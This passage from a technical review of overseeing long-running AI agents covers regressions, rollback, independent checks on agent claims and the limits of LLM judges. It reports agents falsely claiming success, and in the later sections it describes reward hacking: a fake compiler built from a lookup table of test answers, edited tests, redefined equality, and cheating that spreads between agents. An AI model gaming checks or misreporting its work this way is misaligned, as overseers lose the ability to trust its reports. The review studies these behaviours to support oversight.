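| 1 | Type the username | It needs to enter the username | No |
| 2 | Type the password | It needs to enter the password | No |
| 3 | Click "Login" | Both fields are filled in | Yes |
| 4 | Click "Logout" | "Logout link is present, indicating a successful login" | No |

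At step 4, the agent correctly reasoned that the "Logout" link showed the login had worked. It should have stopped there, but it clicked the link. The page then showed "Login" again, and the agent reported that the "Login" link indicated a successful login. The run produced no error message. A checklist would have marked the login as complete at step 3 and left it that way.

Llama undid finished work in 34 of 89 runs (38%). The rate varied from 10% to 60% across eight sessions with the same code and prompt. After three earlier sessions gave rates of 60%, 60% and 50%, the developer nearly published a stable rate of about 55%.

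"Logout" was the first item in the list of page elements that the agent saw. After the developer added three decoy links above it, there were no failures in 26 runs. If the failure rate had stayed at 38%, the chance of that would be about four in a million. At 10%, the rate in the best session, it would be about 6%, so the change probably had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than the first figure suggests. The developer does not consider the change a fix, because the agent still didn't recognize that it had finished, and another layout could bring the failure back. The link's position also can't be the whole explanation, because another model, Mistral Small, saw the link in the same place and always stopped after logging in.

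The developer then ran Mistral Small and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on four tasks, 20 times each, for a total of 160 runs. The table shows how many runs ended in a false claim of success:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reach a target count of page elements | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete items until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

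No agent admitted failure in any of the 160 runs. In 91 of them the agent falsely claimed success, and in another five it ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion. These counts do not separate agents that undid their work from agents that never finished it.

Agents did report failure in a different test. The harness cleared the website's cookies halfway through the login task and reloaded the page, which ended the session. Mistral Small detected the return to the login page and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. An agent may therefore report an obvious interruption even if it misses the effects of its own clicks.

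This is good evidence that the failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. One person wrote the harness, ran the tests and checked the results, and found five measurement errors in the process. The models are small by current standards. The company that hosted the Llama model has withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat the login result under the same conditions.

### Peak retention and recovery

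For tasks with a continuous score, *Beyond Final Scores* measures how much of its best result an agent keeps and how well it recovers from setbacks. Suppose an agent is speeding up a slow program, and a verifier scores each version it saves:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
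| Best so far | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Peak retention is the final score divided by the highest score:

0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75

The agent has kept three quarters of its best result. If the final score is within 0.01 of the peak, retention counts as 1.

A dip begins when the score falls by more than 0.01 from one version to the next. For each dip, let *p* be the score just before it, *d* the score just after the fall, *b* the score the agent climbs back to (at most *p*), and *L* the number of further versions this takes. The credit for recovering is

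(*b* − *d*) / (*p* − *d*) · 1/*L*

At version 3, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The agent regains all the loss in two versions, so its credit is 1 × ½ = 0.50. At version 7, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The agent regains half the loss in two versions, so its credit is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The average credit is 0.375. The full formula also reduces the credit by up to half if the agent tested extra candidates between saved versions. This example assumes it did not.

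A run's overall score is the average of its retention and recovery, about 0.56 here. If a run has no dips, its score is its retention.

The paper applied these measures to seven models on the 36 AutoLab tasks, with three runs per task:

| Model | Scored versions per run | Versions that began a dip | Peak retention | Recovery credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 8.4% | 98.1% | 71.1% |
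| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 6.7% | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 13.4% | 95.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 | 7.0% | 80.4% | 54.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5.2 | 7.7% | 93.2% | 52.9% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 96.2% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 6.9% | 98.8% | 32.3% |

Most models kept nearly all of their best result. The main exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also had the deepest dips, at 0.29 points on average. The combined score varied by type of task, from a low of 0.74 on developing a machine learning model to at least 0.92 on puzzles and on programming graphics processors.

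The combined score favors short runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.92 and GPT-5.5 only 0.86, although GPT-5.5 recovered from its dips much better. Gemini saved so few versions that it had little opportunity to lose anything, and an agent that saved one version and stopped would score a perfect 1. An overseer should therefore look at retention and recovery separately, along with the number of saved versions used to calculate them.

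### How often agents lose ground

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at the 30-minute or 60-minute checkpoint. About four times as many runs gained that much after the first checkpoint. The declines were mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position or overwrite a useful result. In 55 of the 65 runs, the score kept falling at later checkpoints. The researchers conclude that regression is "not the dominant pattern".

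Their count misses some losses. A run that peaked at two hours and then declined would count only if it ended below one of the early checkpoints. A run that lost one subtask while gaining another might show no decline.

Regression looks much more common when researchers retest all earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, each series on a single codebase. Each request began a new conversation, and hidden tests checked that request and all earlier ones. At least one test that had passed later failed in 23% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, and in 43% of attempts by Kimi K3, the worst on this measure.

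The agents mostly broke their own work. Of the 1,251 requests where a regression broke an existing test, 1,111 broke a test for something the agent had built earlier in the series. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (code that modifies how a function behaves). It found in the project's history that they had "only just" been added, concluded that it had no earlier behavior to preserve, and redesigned them. But the agent had added the decorators itself, in a conversation it could no longer see, and the redesign broke two tests from that earlier request.

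Only 14% to 33% of the failed tests later passed, counting tests of features that never worked as well as those that broke. After wrongly submitting a request as complete, three of the models failed the next one 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started from the original developers' code.

The SWE-CI results, from March 2026, were worse. Most of the 20 models avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

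These figures are compatible with the lower count from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, because the coding studies count one broken test out of hundreds as a regression, while the same break would barely change an average score. An overseer will therefore see the total fall fairly rarely, even though it often hides some broken work.

### Rerunning earlier tests

The standard defense is regression testing, which means rerunning tests that have already passed. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 112 programming tasks. Once a unit of work passes its tests, they stay in force for the rest of the run. At regular intervals, the harness copies the agent's files to a separate container and tests the copy there, so the agent can keep working. Regressions still appeared with every agent program examined, but the agents did not see the test results and so could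 not use them to repair the damage.

Repeating every test after every change can take a lot of computing time. If the agent in the database job finished the reports one at a time and compared all the finished ones after each, it would make 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 comparisons. Comparing them after every tenth report would take only 2,100, but an error could then go unnoticed for up to ten reports. Ordinary software tests may cost too little to matter. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each of their checks uses about a tenth of a cent of computing time.

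A method that needs less compute is to rerun only the tests that a change could affect. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave agents a map showing which tests depend on which parts of the code, and the regression rate fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. The rate rose to 9.94% when agents got general instructions for test-driven development without the map. This suggests that telling agents which tests are relevant is more useful than giving them general instructions, but the experiment used two small open-weight models, so the effect on stronger ones is uncertain.

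Repairs need testing as well. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that a request had failed and gave them one chance to fix it, the share of series completed rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. But the share of series with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because some repairs broke other work.

### Going back to a saved state

Some damage is easier to reverse than to repair. If the harness saves the work regularly, the agent can do a rollback, which means returning to a version saved before the mistake.

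Agents rarely return to an earlier approach unprompted. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two agents in seven data science competitions. OpenAI's Codex, running a small model, regained lost points more often than the top human competitors did, but by adjusting its current version. The top humans returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where they could have, and 78% of those returns led to a better score than that of the version they went back to. Codex went back once in all its runs, and the other agent never did.

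The most recent saved version is sometimes the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved edit, then saves an experimental one that fails a required check. Restoring the latest version would bring back the failed edit. The harness should therefore record each saved version's test results and return to one that passed, provided the approval still applies.

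In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's conversation and working files every time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can ask for a list of these saved states, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores the conversation and files to that point and adds the note, so the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After a rejected submission, the agent learned only about the first requirement it had failed. The table shows the share of tasks completed under each way of responding to a rejection:

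| Response to a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with another model approving each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a chosen saved state with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage of rollback over starting again was not statistically significant.

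One task shows why rollback can succeed where continuing and restarting fail. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalog that included six deliberately damaged files, which it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, it tried to recreate the damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. When it restarted, it recovered the originals each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed all 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalog program, which restored the original files and kept the repairs, and the agent completed the task.

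Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than not going back at all. When Zhuang and colleagues restored GPT-5.4's conversation but left its files as they were, the model's record of the work no longer matched the files. It completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without going back. Restoring the state without the notes also lowered the rate, to 51.2%.

The researchers also took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and retried each from the same point. With rollback, 30% succeeded, compared with 8% without it.

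These tasks may favor rollback, because the team designed the benchmark around requirements that affect one another and ordinary operations that are hard to undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, rollback scored only 4.4 points higher than continuing (83.1% against 78.7%), while starting again scored 70.8%. The method also relied on an external verifier to tell the agent that its work had failed. Without that signal, an agent that believes it has succeeded, like the one that logged itself out, has no reason to go back.

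A simpler safeguard is to restore the best version before the run ends. *Beyond Final Scores* describes a harness that tells the agent to save each verified improvement and, before finishing, "restore your best". This and other new instructions together raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the harness and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but brought no clear gain on unrelated ones.

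Like a restart, rollback can discard good work, though only work done after the saved state. If the overseer of the database job restored everything to hour 26, the 13 broken reports would work again, but the agent would lose the reports it had rewritten since. Reversing only the edit to the date function would keep the rewritten reports, but any that depend on the edit might then fail. The overseer would therefore need to rerun all the comparisons.

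AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot recall an email, cancel a payment or undo a change to an outside database, so a live database needs its own backup.

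## Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

An overseer can undo a mistake only after finding it, and an agent that has broken its own work may not report the damage. The overseer therefore needs evidence that the agent has less control over.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence about a run from easiest to hardest for the agent to influence, using the database job as an example.

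| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Which reports the agent claims to have finished, and why it left payroll until last | Whether the claims are true |
| The transcript | Which comparisons the agent ran, and their results at the time | What has broken since, or what happened outside the agent's tools |
| The product, such as the code of a rewritten report | Whether the report has the right columns and follows the instructions | Whether it gives the right figures on the real data |
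| The environment state | Whether the report matches its old version now | How the agent got there, or whether anyone will use the report |
| Outside results | Whether the company paid everyone correctly | Which change caused an error, or anything at all before payday |

The agent can write anything in its summary. The harness logs the transcript, but the agent chooses which commands to run and could run only the tests that are likely to pass. The agent also makes the whole product, but other people can inspect it directly. If a file is missing a column, anyone who opens it can see that, whatever the agent wrote about it.

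Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's validly signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four from the agent's account. The signature authenticates the three entries but doesn't show whether any are missing. Most transcripts have no second record to compare with. *Hearsay* (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the run's record.

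Agents can shape the environment state less easily than the transcript, but evaluators still need the transcript. In *EnvOpt* (2026), a tool rejected an agent's attempt to deliver some audio clips. The agent apologized in one run and claimed success in another, and a verifier that examined only the final state gave both runs full reward. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes the opposite error. A check that required a database change would have failed a run in which nothing changed, although the transcript showed that the agent had completed the task.

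A state check can also miss damage that nobody thought to look for. *Agent-Diff* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing the whole environment before and after the run, so it can detect the deletion of an unrelated record.

### One agent and three evaluators

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much it matters which evidence an evaluator sees. Their agent edited a website's landing page, signup steps and marketing copy to increase signups. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the harness undid it if it was rejected.

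A simulator, rather than real visitors, generated the signups. It calculated their number from the page's size, the length of its copy, the number of signup steps and whether the page clearly prompted visitors to sign up. It used the same simulated visitors throughout a run, so chance could not explain a rise or fall in signups. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before each run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach a secret string stored there.

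They kept the agent the same and changed only the evaluator:

- The agent's own claim: the harness kept any change that the agent made and explained as an improvement.
- A judge: a stronger model read the complete files, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default, and they warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
- The simulator: the harness kept a change only if signups rose.

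Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The table gives the results, with signups averaged over the three runs. Each run started at about 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Changes kept, out of 18 | Kept changes that reduced signups | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
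| The agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

When the agent graded itself, the site ended 19% below its best state. In one of these runs, the agent's first three changes each helped, raising signups from 33 to 104. It removed two signup steps, rewrote the page around a clear prompt and dropped a verification step. It then added social proof above the prompt, an email field and a named testimonial. Each of these additions reduced signups, and the run ended at 91. The agent reported all six changes as improvements.

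The judge was more critical, but it accepted 40% of the changes that did not help and rejected 38% of the real improvements. For example, it approved a styled banner and a list of benefits that together cost 23 signups. It also rejected the removal of a verification step, which gained 7 signups, because this would only add unverified signups, and a real company might well have agreed.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task where success was visible in the product. The page had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of copy. The same judge accepted every change that helped and rejected the rest. When the agent graded itself, half of the changes it kept still achieved nothing. The judge therefore seems to have made its earlier errors because it had the page but no information about how visitors would respond.

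The simulator's error rate was zero by definition, because it accepted a change only when signups rose, and the researchers used the same signup count to decide whether a change had helped. For the same reason, its final state could never be worse than its best. The informative results are that the judge made errors and that these disappeared when success became visible.

The experiment was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per evaluator on each task. Eighteen decisions are too few to measure the judge's error rates precisely. The researchers also wrote the simulator's rules, which determine how often a plausible change backfires. They point out that, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts find plausible fail to help on real websites. But real signups are slow and noisy, so requiring an immediate rise would reject some good changes.

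They also changed how they counted mistaken approvals after drafting the study plan. The draft counted only accepted changes that left signups exactly the same. Every unhelpful change the evaluators accepted lowered signups, so all three would have received perfect scores. The new definition is more sensible, and the paper reports the results under both.

### Could a better judge replace access to the facts?

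Park and Choi conclude that for open-ended goals in the real world, improving the judge is not enough. Their argument has two premises:

1. A judge can assess only what it sees.
2. For some goals, the decisive facts lie outside the transcript.

They infer that a better judge cannot replace access to those facts.

Zhao proves a version of the claim that a judge can assess only what it sees. Suppose two histories leave the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. A judge that reads only those records must give the same verdict for both histories, so "true" and "false" would each be wrong in one of them. A judge that never makes a mistake must answer "undecidable". In the database job, the transcript includes the agent's edit to the date function, but whether the edit breaks a report may depend on dates stored in the database. Until someone runs the report, the transcript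 could look the same either way.

The decisive facts are clearly missing from the transcript in the case of signups, but whether they are missing in other cases depends on the goal and the harness. A harness that reruns the comparison and logs the result puts those facts in the transcript, at least until the next edit. Facts can also be present but hard to see. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 runs in which agents used desktop software. A program that read the software's exact state agreed with human graders on 113 runs, while an LLM judge agreed on 95. The mistakes were often tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

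The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Zhao's proof covers judges that must never be wrong, but a judge that is allowed some mistakes can use experience to guess what it cannot see. The argument needs a further premise, that the judge cannot reliably infer the missing facts from the evidence it has.

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and compares the results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) found that models mostly could not predict the winner from screenshots. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, judges using different models or prompts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88 but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. A panel of 16 votes gave about as much information as two independent votes, so adding more judges helped little.

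A later result is more favorable to judges. In *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a specialized model, UX-1, matched the outcomes of 267 out of 318 past tests (84%). The best general model matched 62%, and always choosing the new version would have matched 43%. Squoosh, the company where Dooskin works, was testing its own product, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, a model can sometimes infer a good deal about facts it cannot see. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, model predictions can replace human responses after being calibrated against real ones. Calibration still requires access to outcomes, but at an earlier stage and for other cases.

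Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, compared judges with and without access more directly. Their 516 records of agent runs covered web searches, files and databases, and office software. They scored judges out of 100 with a measure that falls with both missed successes and false alarms:

| Judge | Without access to the environment | With access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
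| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not in the main test |

Access improved both judges by about 13 points. More reasoning helped less reliably. With access, GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort but 73.8 at high effort, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with reasoning than without. Gemini 3 Pro without access scored higher than GPT-5 mini with access at low effort, so a better judge can make up for some missing access. Both judges that had access still made many errors.

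The conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it holds when the overseer needs confirmation, not just a good guess. A judge's prediction can help decide which payroll reports to check first, but someone still has to run the reports to confirm that they work.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A reviewer can settle many claims from the transcript if they can find the relevant lines. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) introduces a tool for tracing claims to their evidence. While an agent works, the tool copies the session's messages, tool calls and results, and a program turns them into ordered records. A model then groups related records into steps and the steps into phases, such as inspecting the data or checking a result. It also adds links labelled by type, such as a command that *produces* a table or a finding that *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start with a claim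 and follow the links back to the original records.

In one trial, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, and reported one passing test run in its final message. The map showed that the first version of the function had passed its tests before the agent checked how the library handles missing points in a network. The agent then changed the function, added another test and ran the tests again. The reviewer could see which behavior each test had covered.

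In the database job, a map like this could link "payroll report 7 done" to the comparison at hour 9 and to the later edit of the date function. The 16 reports that the agent marked as checked without comparing them would have no supporting link.

The program's records are deterministic, but the model's groups and links can be wrong, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records visible beside the model's output. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions but did not measure whether reviewers found more errors or saved time.

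Replacing the records with a summary would be riskier. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested whether a model could detect policy violations from summaries of computer use. The model scored 0.77 with a summary of about 2,100 tokens and 0.90 with the full log, which averaged 16,800. Most of the lost evidence was in file contents and command outputs.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) adds new tests to the audit. It extracts an agent's claims, works out what would have to be true for them to hold, runs checks and keeps the results. On 445 runs from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark, it was more accurate than the best LLM judge in the comparison. One of its tests showed that a solution the benchmark had accepted violated a condition in the task.

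Transcripts can thus also reveal faults in the verifier. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 50 simulated airline service tasks from τ-Bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and for tasks where better agents did worse. They then used two models to review the records and checked each task by hand. Half the tasks were flawed:

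| Flaw | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The expected answer contradicted the airline's policy | 9 |
| The simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous | 8 |
| The database or the grading was wrong | 8 |

Removing the flawed tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of the rise may be due to how the flaws were found, since the search began with tasks that agents failed and could have missed flaws that let agents pass. Still, an overseer who sees the same unit fail repeatedly should consider whether the test is at fault.

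The records also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed similar shares of the tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to let a customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy.

One objection to auditing transcripts is that it again relies on LLM judges, which Advani found favor confident language. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a finished record is easier than doing the task. They recommend defining the behavior precisely, giving the judge the full instructions and record, and comparing its labels with human labels on examples not used to develop the definition. This advice is sound, but the comparison has to come before anyone relies on the judge's results.

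### Checking the final database

When someone can specify the correct outcome in advance, a program can check for it directly. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the reservation and confirms the request, but leaves the special requests field empty. A grader that read only the agent's answer might pass the run.

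ThinkingBox is a test system for such tasks. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the records, and the agent can change them only through the tools it receives. A simulated customer supplies details, such as the booking reference, when the agent asks. At the end, a program checks the records. The quiet-room task passes only if the booking contains the request and the support ticket is marked as solved with the right resolution. The agent may take any route to this result, because a test that required a fixed sequence of steps would reject valid solutions. A model judges only what the records cannot show, such as whether the agent told the customer that the room was subject to availability.

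Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to test agents on 507 workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, banking support and internal staff support. If a task has *m* checks and *c*ᵢ is 1 when check *i* passes and 0 when it fails, the result is

V = *c*₁ · *c*₂ · … · *c*ₘ

One failed check makes the product zero, so an agent that updates the right booking but also changes someone else's fails. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times:

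| Model | Average success rate | Workflows passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5's average success rate was 66.5%, but it was dependable on about half the workflows and much weaker on the rest. With a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would almost never have passed one 20 times in a row. GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average but was far less consistent. It passed 91.1% of the workflows at least once, so one success is poor evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt.

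Li, Ko and colleagues also classified the failed runs. Averaged across models, 79.9% of these runs involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover, sometimes continuing as though the step had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent's change went through but left the records in the wrong state. A harness that checked only whether the last tool call succeeded could have accepted those runs.

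These workflows are much shorter than a multi-day job, averaging four to nine actions depending on the field. The researchers also removed tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes they could not verify. The results therefore support using state checks for work with a definite correct outcome, but do not show how to write such a check for a research report.

### A procedure for a multi-day run

Suppose the company repeats the database job, this time with its own checks. Comparing all 200 reports with their old versions takes an hour.

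Before the run, the overseer should write down exactly what a claim of completion will mean. Zhao recommends specifying the rule, the scope, the records with their writers, and how to reach a verdict:

| Element | Entry for the database job |
|---|---|
| Rule | Each report gives the same figures as its old version for each of the past 12 months |
| Scope | All 200 reports on the finance team's list, at the end of the run |
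| Records and writers | The list, which the finance team keeps, and the comparison results, which the overseer's test account writes |
| Verdict | One mismatch refutes the claim. If there is no mismatch but a result is missing, the claim is undecided |

The overseer should write the comparison script from the task and the starting data, before seeing any of the agent's work. *Veritas* (2026) applies the same restriction when it generates verifiers automatically. The overseer should also test the script, which should pass a report compared with itself and fail a deliberately broken one. The overseer should then set the budget and each report's weight, and save a clean copy of the new database.

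During the run, the harness can do a small check every hour and a full check every six hours. The hourly check reruns 20 reports chosen at random from those that have already passed, which takes six minutes. If one edit has broken 13 of 84 accepted reports, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one. The hourly check would probably have exposed the faulty date function by hour 27. If only one of the 84 is broken, the chance falls to 24%, so the full check is still necessary. The harness should also run the full check whenever the agent claims to have finished.

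At each full check, the overseer should record:

- how many reports pass now, how many have ever passed, and the current total;
- which reports have broken, and the last saved version in which they worked;
- which reports have never passed;
- the money and time spent;
- any changes to the database outside the reports;
- the number of finished reports that the agent claims.

The overseer should also trace five claims from the agent's latest summary to their evidence. If the agent's count exceeds the verified count, giving the agent the list of failed reports will usually help it more than asking it to check its work again.

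The agent can have its own copy of the comparison script, but the results that count should come from a copy it cannot change. That copy should run under a separate account with read-only access to the agent's files. Before the run, the overseer can test the separation as Park and Choi did, by placing a harmless secret beside the protected script and confirming that the agent's account cannot read it. The overseer can also change a few records in test copies of both databases and compare the reports again, which will catch any reports that return stored totals.

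Around hour 30, a payroll clerk should try some of the finished reports. The clerk may notice a problem that the comparison cannot detect, such as a report that matches its old version but is too slow to use.

The costs might look like this for a 60-hour run:

| Work | People's time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules and script, and test the script | 4 hours | Negligible |
| 50 hourly samples | None | 5 hours |
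| 10 full comparisons | None | 10 hours |
| Review 10 sets of results and trace the claims | 5 hours | Negligible |
| Trial by a payroll clerk | 2 hours | Negligible |
| **Total** | **11 hours** | **15 hours** |

These are rough estimates for an invented job. The real computing time would be lower, because the early comparisons would cover only the few reports the agent had rewritten. The checks can run on a copy of the work, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them.

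Most of the cost is people's time, and much of that goes into preparation, which takes nearly as long for 20 reports as for 200. Park and Choi consider a separate evaluator excessive for work that is quick, one-off or easy to check from the transcript. They planned to test whether the cost of outside evaluation could outweigh its benefit, but did not do so in their pilot. A company that cannot spare 11 hours could trace fewer claims and make full comparisons less often, but it should still make a final one before it switches off the old database.

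## Where independent checks fail

The procedure for the database job depends on the comparison script, which counts a report as done if it matches its old version, however the agent made it match. An agent could therefore pass the check without doing the work. For some work, such as original research, nobody knows how to write a test that determines whether the result is good.

### Goodhart's law

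According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once someone treats it as a target. In the database job, matching the past twelve months is good evidence that a report works if the agent was trying to write a working report. But an agent trying only to match the figures could store the old totals in the new report and print them. The report would pass the comparison and be wrong next month. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

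Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding any requirements, so a genuine solution should pass both sets. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference:

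Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One task was to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the machine. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a fake compiler that looked up the answer to each test. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the fake because its visible score was higher. Restoring the best-scoring version at the end of a run protects against regressions, but here it would also have kept the fake.

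Most of the gaps had more innocent causes. One agent wrote a database program with separate code for each type of query. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts could not work together. An agent can therefore optimize for a test without intending to cheat. The gap tended to grow with program size, and giving agents more steps did not reliably close it.

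A long run makes the problem worse because it gives an agent more chances to find a weakness. Suppose each submission independently has a 1% chance of getting past the grader through some flaw, perhaps by accident. GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 submissions per failed run in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. With that many submissions, the chance that at least one gets through this way is 21%. With 100, it is 63%.

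### Tests that only a cheat can pass

A score alone cannot distinguish a fake solution from a real one, because both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and report any that were wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would fail the altered tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheated.

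When one expected result in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or redefined "equal" so that any answer would count as correct.

The researchers also tried to reduce cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

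| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and call a person | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call a person | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

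Instructions that nearly eliminated cheating on short problems did little on larger ones. The option to stop worked much better for the OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short problems but 42% to 65% on the software projects, which most resemble a long run.

An overseer could use the method by adding an impossible unit to a job. In the database migration, the unit might be a report whose "old" figures contradict its written definition, with instructions to follow the definition. If the report passes, the agent has broken the instructions, but a failure is only weak evidence of honesty elsewhere, because the agent might have recognized the trap.

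### How one accepted cheat spreads

The ImpossibleBench figures come from 2025 models working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used the same kind of faulty test in November 2026 to study agents that share their work. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

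| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

The agents in the third row used a model that rarely cheated alone. Seeing one accepted cheat changed its behavior, although its instructions still forbade cheating. Catching the cheat helped, but about a third of the agents that saw a cheat after the AI review still cheated.

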